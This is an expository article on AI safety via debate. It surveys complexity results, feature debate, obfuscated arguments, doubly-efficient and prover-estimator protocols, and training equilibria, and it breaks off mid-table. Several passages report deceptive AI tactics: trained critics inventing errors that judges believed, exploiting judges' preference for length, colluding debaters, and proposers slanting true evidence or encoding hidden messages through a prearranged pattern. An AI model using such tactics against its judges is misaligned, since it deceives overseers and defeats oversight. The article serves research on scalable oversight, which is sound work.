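With one player, Alice supplies a text x and the judge checks it. This lets the judge settle any question in NP, the class of questions for which every "yes" has a proof the judge can check in polynomial time. One such question is whether a delivery van can visit 50 towns in under 1,000 miles. Finding such a route may be very hard, but if Alice gives one, the judge only has to add up the distances.

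With Bob's reply y, the judge can settle questions in the class Σ₂P, which have the form "is there an x such that, for every y, a polynomial-time check succeeds?" Suppose the question is whether some shorter program gives the same output as a given fast program on every 40-bit input. Alice writes the shorter program. Without Bob, the judge would have to test about a trillion inputs. If the programs differ on any input, Bob can name one, and the judge runs both programs on it.

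Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and moves the judge up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in board games of limited length and simulations with exponentially many steps. Most theorists believe that it is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

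Irving and colleagues prove the result by citing a standard textbook theorem. The idea is to halve the computation repeatedly. An algorithm with s bits of memory can be in only about 2ˢ states, so it must finish within about 2ˢ steps or loop forever. Alice gives the computation's result and the contents of memory halfway through. If her result is false, at least one half of the computation must contain an error, and Bob says which. Alice then gives the memory contents at the midpoint of that half, Bob chooses again, and after about s rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. If Alice told the truth from the start, every step is correct and Bob has no error to point to.

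Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | How she splits it | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 primes | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 primes | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 primes | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 prime | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

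The judge checks that each pair of numbers adds up and sees that 9 is 3 × 3, so Alice loses. She could have chosen a different place for the extra prime, but she had to put it somewhere. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take about 100 rounds, with one addition per round and one primality test at the end. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues knew of would need roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a quadrillion.

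In this setting the condition on F holds with the widest possible margin, since the lowest score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proposer must also be able to defend "no" when it is the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues therefore require that exactly one answer to each question has a winning defence. For a fixed number of turns, this limits the questions to those where "yes" and "no" can each be defended when correct. The restriction is unnecessary for PSPACE, because the opposite of any question in PSPACE is also in PSPACE.

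The proof makes the strong assumptions that both players play perfectly and that the judge never errs and follows a rule designed for the problem. It also assumes that the computation doesn't involve chance. In a random simulation, Alice could choose a slightly lucky outcome at each step and reach an absurd result without taking any single step that Bob could show to be false. Irving and colleagues left that problem open. They also called the whole argument an analogy and didn't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

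Lechner and colleagues think the analogy gives a misleading picture of what a capable AI is good at. Even a very intelligent machine is unlikely to solve the hardest instances of NP problems. When a system seems to do so, they argue, it has probably learned something about the instances that occur in the world. Its advantage over people may lie in what it has learned, which the proof does not cover. A player also may not be able to find a winning strategy that exists, and a critic of limited ability may fail to find a flaw that both players know is there. More recent theory addresses that difficulty by restricting the kind of problem. Li and colleagues, for example, prove a worst-case guarantee for problems that break into subproblems in a sufficiently stable way.

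### A model in which debate can succeed or fail

The complexity argument relies on a judge chosen to suit the question. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, ask which questions debate answers correctly when the judge and the rules are fixed. They use the original form of the game, in which both players give answers, and divide it into two phases.

In the answering phase, both players learn the state of the world and choose answers at the same time. In the argumentation phase, they take turns making arguments. The judge then runs one experiment, such as checking a disputed fact, and divides the reward so that one player's gain is the other's loss. The higher-scoring player's answer becomes the result of the debate, and its distance from the truth is the debate error.

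The argumentation phase is a zero-sum game in which each player sees every move, as in chess. All equilibria of such a game give a player the same expected reward, called the value of the game. Players can therefore work out the value of each pair of answers, assuming both sides argue optimally. In the answering phase, they need only a table of these values to choose their answers. F(a) has the same role in the proposer–critic game, since it is the value of answer a when both sides argue optimally.

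Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if every equilibrium gives a result with zero error in every possible state of the world. They also define weaker versions, which allow a small error or require accuracy only on average.

Feature debate is a toy model for studying when debate favours the correct answer. The world is a long list of numbers, called features, and the question asks for a quantity that depends on them. Each player can make N arguments, each of which reveals one feature. The arguments are truthful because the judge could check and punish a lie. The judge starts with accurate probabilities for the features and updates them correctly. Each player tries to give the answer closer to the judge's final belief.

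If the quantity depends on at most N features, the debate is truth-promoting. Either player can reveal every relevant feature alone, so the judge will reach the right answer whatever the opponent does. Both players know this in advance, so they answer truthfully.

One more relevant feature can break the guarantee. Suppose each player can reveal three features, and the question is whether ten particular features all equal 1. Each feature was set by a fair coin flip, and all ten happen to be 1, so the true answer is yes. A player arguing for yes can reveal three of them. The other player reveals irrelevant features, leaving seven of the ten unknown. The judge then gives a probability of (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128, that all ten equal 1. Players who foresee this do best to answer 1/128, which is almost as wrong as possible. If the question is whether the number of 1s among the ten is odd, the judge's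 belief stays at one half until the last feature is known, so both players answer one half.

The failure with ten features depends partly on how little the players can say. If a player could claim that all ten equal 1 and challenge the opponent to name an exception, the opponent could not, and one exchange would settle the question. Kovařík and Carey leave such high-level claims out of the model but regard them as critical to the success of real debates. Their judge also naively ignores the fact that the players chose which features to reveal. A more suspicious judge might notice that one player kept talking about irrelevant things.

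A debate can also come close to the truth before the players have made all their arguments. Kovařík and Carey consider arguments that are independent pieces of evidence, such as the pros and cons of buying a car. The weights of such arguments add up on a log-odds scale, which is the logarithm of the probability for divided by the probability against. Suppose the odds start even, the arguments for have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and those against have weights of 2, 1 and 1. All the evidence together gives 6 − 4 = 2, or a probability of 88 per cent. After one argument each, the judge is at 3 − 2 = 1, or 73 per cent. After two each, the judge is at 5 − 3 = 2, which is already right because the remaining arguments cancel out. The error depends on the imbalance in the remaining arguments, so short debates work well when both sides have used their important ones.

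Kovařík and Carey suggest a practical test, reversing the order in which the players argue. If this changes the rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. But the test can miss a failure, as when the question is whether the number of 1s is odd. The order then makes no difference, and the answer is still wrong by one half.

### Why the rewards must be zero-sum

In both the complexity argument and feature debate, whatever one player gains the other loses. In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, Kovařík argues that debate would probably stop working if people tried to make it less harsh and more productive, for example by rewarding both players for good answers or penalising both for leaving the judge confused.

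His example is a critic who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out raises the critic's chance of winning by 5 per cent but carries a 10 per cent risk of confusing the judge. Suppose the critic would otherwise win half the time, and would win 55 per cent of the time if the judge isn't confused. If confusion means a draw worth half a point to each side, the expected reward for pointing out the flaw is

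$$0.9 \times 0.55 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.545$$

This is better than 0.50, so the critic speaks up. If confusion means that both players lose, the last term disappears and the expected reward falls to 0.495, so the critic does slightly better by keeping quiet about a fatal flaw.

The same problem arises whenever the total reward can change, because the players then share an interest in keeping it high. Kovařík and Carey describe this bargain as each player agreeing not to tell on the other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents for honesty but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty that could go into the reward. The agents could agree on false statements that sounded consistent. The minimum over critiques describes the critic's behaviour only if the critic wants J(a,c) to be as low as possible. If the critic has any other aim, the proposer no longer has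 to prepare for the strongest critique.

Commenters on Kovařík's post pointed out that opposed rewards don't guarantee opposed goals. Training might give two models different aims that usually coincide with winning, and the models could cooperate in a situation that satisfies both aims. Even players with exactly opposite aims can cooperate if their beliefs differ. In Kovařík's example, one person thinks an object is chocolate and an enemy thinks it is poison, so both want the first person to eat it. He replies that two copies of the same model would mostly share beliefs and aims, which is another reason to train one model in both roles. Kenton and colleagues accept that already misaligned models could easily collude to fool the judge. They propose starting with models that don't collude and training them in a way that discourages collusion from the outset.

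### The case for a one-sided critic

Zero-sum rewards give the critic an incentive to attack even correct answers. Kenton and colleagues defend this because they discard the critic after training, so they care only whether its behaviour leads the proposer to a correct and well-aligned answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They would consider the debate to be working correctly even if the critic lied.

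The aim is to make the strongest possible case against each answer. A critic that raised only the faults it was sure of would leave out those it merely suspected. Training a critic to be fair would also require a reward for fairness, and a developer without an answer key can't tell a fair objection to a wrong answer from an unfair objection to a correct one. Exaggeration does little harm to the proposer's choice if it weakens correct and wrong answers about equally.

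The experiments by Kenton and colleagues give this argument some support. In some runs they told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and raising only flaws that mattered. In others they told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Training produced the same adversarial nitpicking in both cases, so the reward eventually overrode the instruction to be fair. In another run, with a weakened judge, they told both players to mislead. The proposer soon ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly, but the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge often believed it. The judge's verdicts became less accurate, yet the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. The condition on F allows this pattern, although the evidence comes only from mathematics problems with definite answers.

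Using a one-sided critic removes a safeguard that Irving and colleagues valued in the original game, where both players can defend the same true answer, so neither has to lie. In the proposer–critic game, the critic can't earn much reward against a sound answer without misleading the judge. When one model plays both roles, developers deploy a model that has practised misleading the judge. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous, but replied that training without a critic carries the same risk and that their attempts to make the game less adversarial seemed to make matters worse.

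Kenton and colleagues also found that the critic needs limits. In preliminary runs with no cap on critique length, the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. When nearly every answer loses, a correct answer gets hardly more reward than a wrong one, so the proposer has little to learn from.

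## When the correct answer loses: misleading and uncheckable arguments

Some correct answer must outscore every wrong one under critique, but this condition can fail in several ways. The critic may persuade the judge with a false objection. A wrong answer may rest on an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Or true statements may together create a false impression.

### False critiques and the right of reply

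Suppose A, the correct program in the invented example, has a few odd-looking lines to handle the unusual input on which B fails. The critic now has a third critique, c3, a false claim that the program corrupts its output, with a made-up trace as evidence. The claim is believable against A because of the odd lines, and less believable against B.

| Answer | With c1 (counterexample to B) | With c2 (rhetoric) | With c3 (invented bug) | Lowest score under critique |
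|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B (plausible, wrong) | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| C (poor) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The invented bug lowers A's score from 0.70 to 0.10, and the real counterexample lowers B's from 0.85 to 0.15, so B wins. The critiques lower B's score by only 0.10 more than A's, which is too little to cancel B's initial lead of 0.15. Direct optimisation also chose B, so here the critic fails to help. But if the judge had initially given A 0.90, direct optimisation would have chosen correctly, and adding the critic would have caused the mistake. Such critiques are plausible, since Kenton and colleagues saw a trained critic invent arithmetic errors that the judge often believed.

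The usual remedy is a rebuttal. The proposer of A can ask the judge to run the program on the input in the made-up trace and compare the results. Suppose this brings A's score back to 0.65, while B's best reply to the real counterexample still leaves B at 0.20. A then wins, as it would with any score above 0.20.

This works because the false critique makes a prediction that the judge can test. If the judge can't test it, the rebuttal only sets one confident statement against another. Length matters too, because a critic can invent a fault in one sentence and the proposer may need a page to disprove it.

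In the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran with human players in 2019, the right of reply did not reliably lead judges to the correct answer. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a clearly worse one, and both wrote freely. In one exchange about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Moves like this made it hard for judges to track which objections had been answered. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes' reading, but free-form debates remained unreliable even when very able, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

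Barnes and colleagues therefore made the rules stricter. A debater had to concede or challenge each objection. A conceded objection became part of that debater's argument, and a challenged one could become the whole subject of the next round. The winner of the last and narrowest round won the debate. Dishonest debaters then made ambiguous arguments, which the limit of 250 characters allowed, and could later claim to have meant whatever suited them.

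Cross-examination was the answer to this. The opponent may question a copy of the debater as it was when it made the statement, before it knew where the debate would go. If the copy's explanation conflicts with the debater's later one, the opponent can show the judge both. Human debaters could only approximate this, for example with a teammate who had read the debate up to that point. With a language model, this only requires removing the later messages from its context. In theory, cross-examination extends what perfect players can prove to a limited judge from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. Barnes and colleagues thought it also helped in practice, but they gave no success rate.

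### Flaws that nobody can find

These stricter rules depend on an honest critic being able to find the flaw in a wrong argument. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, report that dishonest human debaters often prevented this by building a long argument with a fatal error somewhere in it. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but couldn't identify the faulty step. An argument stood unless the opponent could point out a flaw, so the wrong answer won. Barnes and Christiano called this kind of argument an obfuscated argument.

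They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number built to be hard to factor. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors besides itself. Fast tests can show that it does without finding those factors. The dishonest debater says that it doesn't, because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't confidently say which without learning where the factors lie. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the range, the honest debater becomes less likely to guess which claim is false, and working it out gets no easier.

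A similar construction works in ordinary logic. A debater defending a false claim P can choose a statement Q that has an even chance of being true, then assert that Q is true and that if Q is true, so is P. Exactly one of these assertions is false, the first if Q is false and the second if Q is true. The debater can defend each assertion by splitting it in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 parts, of which one is false. A judge who checks 50 of them at random has about a 5 per cent chance of finding it.

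Idealised debate would still reject the wrong answer, because its minimum includes critiques that no real critic could write at reasonable cost.

The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can look the same as obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano drew up honest arguments for some of their physics questions, and each had about 30 statements before they had expanded half of it. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single statement, which they thought was probably unreasonable. A dishonest critic can say that such an argument surely contains an error somewhere, just as an honest critic says of an obfuscated one. Obfuscated arguments therefore win if the judge accepts arguments until someone finds a flaw, but long honest ones lose if the judge rejects arguments until someone has checked every step.

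Barnes and Christiano trace the problem to the difference between knowing an answer and being able to prove it to a layperson. A physicist may be right to feel 90 per cent sure of an answer because of concepts and instincts built up over many problems. Justifying that confidence in steps a layperson can check may take a very long argument, with a structure unlike the physicist's own reasoning. The physicist's expertise is then little help in finding a mistake in the argument.

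The evidence comes from a small group of people debating physics puzzles. They believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. A commenter on their post suggested that the honest debater should argue directly that the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. Another participant agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted that a debater could justify the suspicion to a judge when it rests on intuition about which approaches get messy.

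### Writing out every step

One way to deal with hidden flaws is to forbid arguments that leave anything out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the proposer to carry out a task in steps that a person could check, and to record every step. In the simplest version, the critic reads the record and names one step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A critic that can do the task itself can find any error by comparing the recorded steps with its own.

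"Doubly efficient" refers to the work of the honest player and the judge. For a task of T steps, the honest player needs time proportional to about T log T, little more than the task itself takes, and it wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows.

Human judgement is rarely a fixed yes or no, so a second version allows for chance. At each uncertain step, the proposer states the probability of a "yes". Each player then supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's. The players add the two numbers, subtract 1 if the total is 1 or more, and record a "yes" if the result is no higher than the stated probability. Neither player can choose the outcome alone, so the proposer cannot pick a slightly lucky one at every step of a simulation. Irving and colleagues had left this problem open in 2018.

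Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to combine studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions say to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. The proposer leaves one out and states a probability of three in four that a human rater would call it flawed. If the critic disputes this, the judge asks human raters about that study, and nobody has to check the rest of the analysis. The proposer wins if the share of raters who call the study flawed is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise the critic wins.

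The proof for uncertain judgements also requires that if the probabilities of human answers all shift by at most some small amount, the probability of the final result shifts by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with K², so it stays constant in T only if K does. Under these conditions, a correct claim wins at least three times in five and a wrong one at most twice in five, and repeating the debate widens the gap. The researchers also checked this theorem with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

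The constants are far from practical. Even with K equal to 1, the judge in the published protocol draws about 20 million samples to settle one disputed step. The theory shows that this number doesn't grow with the task, but an experimenter would have to find out how few samples are enough.

The more basic limitation is that the proposer must write everything down. In the code-review example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the proposer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) adds that an AI system may reach an answer by a short computation, while the version that people can judge is too long for the system to produce. Exploring only part of that long version would take less work, but would again allow hidden flaws. The 2023 proof also allows for random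 errors in human judgement, but leaves open what happens if people answer some questions incorrectly every time.

### Asking the critic for probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues return to partial exploration but give the critic an easier job. The proposer, or prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and the critic, or estimator, only has to say how likely each is to be true. The proposer then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in the next round. If it is right about the direction of the error, it earns a reward proportional to the error's size. In the last round, a human judgement serves as the truth, and in earlier rounds the critic's new estimates do.

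Suppose the proposer offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. The critic gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. In a final round, the proposer picks one and says that the estimate is too low. The proposer gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so its average gain is zero. The critic breaks even against an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw, because the proposer is now the one who has to point to an error.

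The same estimates cause trouble for an honest proposer. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, the critic can still give each 90 per cent and insist that the conclusion is false. Each estimate is off by only 0.1, so the proposer can expose only a small error although the critic is completely wrong about the conclusion. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable. If the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, then

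$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \;\le\; \rho\,\varepsilon$$

The number ρ measures how delicate an argument is. It is 10 for an argument with ten subclaims that must all hold, and can be about 4 for one whose conclusion rests on a clear majority of many findings.

If an honest proposer has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it, its expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels into which the argument is broken down. If the critic plays well, a proposer that is correct with probability p can expect at most p/ρ^(d+1) plus a small term η, so wrong answers lower its reward. This upper limit holds even if the argument is unstable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability is needed for usefulness, not safety. Without stability, a proposer still doesn't benefit from wrong answers, but a correct answer may lose too. They suggest that debaters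 might give machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, which tend to be delicate, and use this protocol for conclusions that rest on a body of uncertain evidence.

The amount of computing the critic needs depends heavily on q, the number of subclaims at each level. The bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Another factor is 1/η². With ρ at 4 and three levels, the honest proposer's guaranteed reward is 1/256, so η must be even smaller for the difference to show. The proof also shows only that a suitable critic exists. It constructs one by a procedure that needs the true answers, which nobody could run in practice, so training would have to find such a critic in some other way.

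An earlier version of the theory defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The three researchers who later joined the project found the error and corrected it by using the separate probability of each subclaim, as in the formula above.

### Rejecting arguments that are too delicate

Li and colleagues handle the same class of problems with simpler rules. The proposer breaks a claim into parts and says which are true. If the critic shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks one part at random, and the debate continues on it.

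In one example from a social science project, the proposer claims that most of the sound published papers support a certain statistical assumption. Suppose there are 99 such papers and the proposer says that 66 support it. If most of the papers are actually against the assumption, at most 49 support it, so the proposer has misreported at least 17 of the 66. A critic who doesn't know which reports are false can therefore pick one of the 66 at random and have a chance of at least 17/66, or about a quarter, of finding a false one.

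Now suppose the proposer claims 50 supporting papers out of 99. One false report would overturn the majority, and a random check would find it only one time in 50. The critic points this out and the proposer loses, even if all 50 reports are accurate. Li and colleagues think this outcome is reasonable when every part depends on fuzzy human judgement.

For other kinds of argument, the critic gives each part a weight t that reflects how often to check it. Call a set of parts critical if reversing all of its answers would reverse the conclusion. The sensitivity of the argument is then

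$$\rho \;=\; \min \sum_i t_i \qquad \text{subject to} \quad t_i \ge 0 \;\text{ and }\; \sum_{i \in S} t_i \ge 1 \;\text{ for every critical set } S$$

The critic picks part i with probability t_i/ρ. If the conclusion is wrong, the false parts form a critical set, so their weights add up to at least 1 and the critic picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example with 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or roughly 4. In the example with 50, each gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. Complexity theorists call ρ fractional block sensitivity. It captures the same property as the stability condition in prover-estimator debate.

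The chances multiply when the debate has several levels. If each paper's soundness depends in turn on 99 smaller claims, and each of those on another 99, the full argument ends in 99³ = 970,299 judgements. The table compares arguments with the same form at all three levels.

| How the conclusion depends on its 99 parts | Fewest errors that could overturn it | Minimum chance that one check finds an error | Minimum chance over three levels |
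|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, with 66 said to be in favour | 17 | about 1 in 4 | 1 in 64 |
| Majority, with 50 said to be in favour | 1 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 1 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

For the robust argument, each run of the debate has a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of catching a wrong answer, so about 190 runs would catch it at least once with 95 per cent probability. Each run ends in one human judgement. An honest proposer who can give a robust argument wins every run.

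That last guarantee holds only if the judge's answers are always correct. If the judge makes a mistake in 1 per cent of final checks, a correct answer loses 1 per cent of its runs, and a wrong answer may lose only about 2.5 per cent. The reward still favours the correct answer, but training needs many runs to detect the difference, and a single loss no longer proves that an answer is wrong.

The guarantee has two advantages over the one for prover-estimator debate. It holds for each question rather than on average over many. Honesty is also the best strategy whatever the other player does, whereas the prover-estimator result assumes that the critic gives its best reply to the proposer's chosen strategy.

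Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better for an argument of a given sensitivity. They combine the critic and the judge into one checker, which sees the whole breakdown and may ask m questions of human judgement. If the conclusion is true, then however the checker spreads its questions, there is some critical set of final judgements for which the chance that it asks about any of them is at most m/ρ^d. Reversing the truth of exactly those judgements makes the conclusion false, but the checker can't tell the two cases apart unless it asks about one of them. To be right 95 per cent of the time in both cases, it needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions, which is 58 when ρ is 4 and there are three levels.

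Doubly-efficient debate doesn't escape this limit, even though it uses only a constant number of human judgements. Its critic has to work through the entire argument, predicting human judgement at each step, and the lower bound counts those predictions as questions. The bound also assumes that debaters treat human judgement as a black box, asking it questions but not using any knowledge of how it works. Proofs such as the one for PSPACE with a single prover get their power from using details of the computation they check. Li and colleagues think it implausible to do the same with people, though some weaker assumption might help. They also wonder whether a critic could gain by using its own ability to solve the problem, which their protocol hardly uses.

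This largely confirms Barnes and Christiano's 2020 suspicion that an argument may deserve trust only if random checking would expose a flaw, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. There is now a proof that debate can handle the second, more robust kind. A correct answer that depends on a long chain of necessary steps still loses, unless the proposer can find a more robust argument for it or write out the whole chain.

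If an argument is robust enough, a critic may not be necessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) design protocols in which a single prover convinces the judge about computations that rely on human judgement. According to Li and colleagues, one version works when the conclusion would stay the same even if a small fraction of the judgements were wrong, which is a special case of low sensitivity. This version requires the players to fix the whole computation in advance, whereas a debate lets the proposer break down the claim as it goes along.

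### True statements that mislead

The question about the ice cube with an air bubble shows how true statements can mislead. Ice takes up more room than the water it melts into, the bubble contains no water, and its air escapes when the ice melts. Together, these facts suggest that the water level falls. The omitted fact is that a floating cube displaces its own weight of water, so the meltwater fills the space the cube took up below the surface and the level stays the same.

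Barnes and colleagues often saw dishonest debaters break a problem down in an unhelpful way and then make true claims within that framework. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack the misleading account than when they gave their own explanation, so the researchers had both sides make a positive case. The critic in the proposer–critic game only attacks, so it may be at the same disadvantage unless its critique can include a better explanation.

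When a misleading argument consists entirely of true claims, rules that narrow the debate to one claim make it harder to rebut, because the honest debater has no false claim to pick. Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which answer is better, given everything said in that round. The honest debater can choose to argue about this question and explain what the true claims leave out.

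Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, examine a subtler case, in which the judge reaches the correct verdict but the debate also influences what the judge believes about something else. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and the proposer also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can win with accurate evidence while favouring the items that point to poor maintenance. The correct answer still wins, so the verdict doesn't show that the evidence was slanted.

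The mathematical model uses the version of doubly-efficient debate with uncertain judgements. At each step, an honest proposer estimates a probability by simulation and reports it. A slanted proposer adds a small amount Δ to the estimate if the hidden hypothesis is true and subtracts Δ if it is false. The critic makes its own estimate and objects if it differs from the reported one by 1/(2d) or more, where d is about 150 times K, the sensitivity constant from the original proof.

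If Δ is below 1/(16d), the slant changes the proposer's chance of winning by hardly anything. The chance stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the underlying computation returns a "yes". Meanwhile, the information that the record gives away about the hidden hypothesis is at least of the order of

$$h \cdot \min\{1,\; \Delta^2 T\}$$

where h is the initial uncertainty about the hypothesis, in bits, and T is the number of steps. The result assumes that every step is genuinely uncertain, with a probability between 1 and 99 per cent.

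With K equal to 1, this undetected slant is less than 0.05 percentage points per step. Ignoring constant factors, the debate would need nearly 6 million steps before Δ²T reached 1. The leak is therefore slow, but the protocol is meant for very long computations. Holland and colleagues measure the information in the record, whether or not the judge notices it or is swayed by it. They establish an opportunity to mislead but don't test its effect with language models or human judges.

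The proposed remedy is to let the critic also object to a steady slant in the proposer's reports. The judge compares the reports with human judgement over the last W steps and averages the differences, which tends to cancel random errors but not a steady slant. A proposer with a slant of 1/(d√W) or more then wins at most once in 150 debates, while an unslanted one with a correct claim wins at least three in five. The window has to be longer than 256 steps to rule out any of the slants below 1/(16d), and a longer window means more work for the judge. A proposer could also reverse its slant from step to step in a prearranged pattern, which would keep the average near zero and still convey the information to anyone who knew the pattern.

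## Whether training can reach the game's solution

The results so far describe which answer wins when both players play perfectly. But training starts with players who play badly and changes them a little at a time in response to rewards. A correct answer may have a winning defence that the proposer never finds, and players can keep changing their strategies without settling on one.

### Why the order of moves matters

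In a new example, the proposer can give one of two answers, A or B, each with one weak point. The critic can aim its critique at either weak point. The proposer scores 0.2 if the critique hits the answer given and 0.8 if it misses.

| Answer | Critique aimed at A | Critique aimed at B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A critic that reads the answer first will aim at that answer, so the proposer scores 0.2 whichever it gives. If the critic has to commit first, the proposer gives the other answer and scores 0.8. In symbols:

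$$\max_a \min_c J(a,c) = 0.2 \qquad\qquad \min_c \max_a J(a,c) = 0.8$$

If both players move at once, each does best by being unpredictable. If the proposer gives A with probability p, its average score is 0.8 − 0.6p against a critique aimed at A and 0.2 + 0.6p against one aimed at B. The critic will choose the critique that gives the lower score, so the proposer does best by setting p to one half, which makes both scores 0.5.

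In a debate the critic reads the answer before replying, which suggests that 0.2 is the relevant figure. But a critic's behavior changes slowly during training. If it has only learned to attack answers like A, it will attack B badly even after reading it. The proposer can switch to B and score 0.8 until the critic learns to attack B. A critic that learns too slowly is in much the same position as one that had to commit first.

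### Nash, Stackelberg and dominant strategies

When both players in the example move at once, the only Nash equilibrium is for each to choose at random with equal chances. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the proposer always gave A, the critic would always aim at A, and the proposer would then prefer B.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy knowing that the other, the follower, will see it and give its best reply. A proposer that commits to one answer as leader scores 0.2. If it could commit to choosing its answer by coin toss and hide the result from the critic, it would score 0.5.

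A dominant strategy is best whatever the other player does. Neither player has one when they move at the same time. A critic that reads the answer first has one, which is to aim its critique at whichever answer it reads. The proposer would also have one if there were a third answer that scored 0.9 under both critiques.

Prover-estimator debate, in which the critic estimates how likely the proposer's subclaims are to be true, comes with a guarantee about Stackelberg equilibria in which the proposer leads. The critic has to follow because the proof constructs it from the proposer's strategy, which must therefore be fixed first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in every approximate equilibrium of this kind, the proposer answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. "Approximate" means that neither player falls short of its best option by more than α, where

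$$\alpha < \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

To guarantee 95 per cent accuracy, ε must be 0.01. If the argument has sensitivity ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels, α must be below 0.01/256, or about 0.00004, in a game with rewards between −1 and 1. The theorem also requires the proposer's argument to be stable on all but about one question in 25,600, and the proposer to know the answers to all its subclaims equally often. Training could come close to the solution by any ordinary standard and still fall outside these margins.

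Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a developer can use the proposer's average reward to check whether training has succeeded, because the reward of a proposer that is often wrong should fall below a known threshold. This check works only if the critic replies well, since a wrong proposer can also earn a high reward against a weak critic. They recommend updating the critic several times for each update to the proposer, so that the proposer always learns from debates against something close to the best reply. This addresses the slow critic in the example, but most of the updates go to a model that the developer will discard.

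The sensitivity-based protocol of Li and colleagues makes honesty a dominant strategy for both players. They write that training for dominant strategies is in practice much more stable and tractable than training for Stackelberg equilibria, but they give no supporting experiments. The claim is plausible because each player's best strategy stays the same when the other player changes. The critic's job is to choose which part of the argument to check. This is mostly calculation, so a program could do it and only the proposer would need training.

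A dominant strategy can still tie with a worse one. Suppose a badly trained critic always picks a part that is true. A dishonest proposer then wins every run, just as an honest one does, and training does not favour honesty until the critic improves.

### Learning from repeated play

The theory of repeated games offers a way to measure learning without knowing the solution in advance. A player's regret after T rounds is the total reward it would have earned from the best single fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight, minus the total it actually earned. Suppose neither player's regret is more than R. Let x̄ be the proposer's average strategy over the T rounds and ȳ the critic's. Then

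$$\max_a J(a,\bar y) \;-\; \min_c J(\bar x,c) \;\le\; \frac{2R}{T}$$

The left-hand side is the combined amount the two players could gain by departing from their average strategies. If regret grows more slowly than T, this amount shrinks towards zero, and the averages approach a Nash equilibrium.

The players themselves may never approach the game's solution. This can happen in the two-answer game if they move simultaneously in each round and, between rounds, take turns switching to the best reply to the other's last move.

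| Round | Answer | Critique aimed at | Proposer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0.2 |
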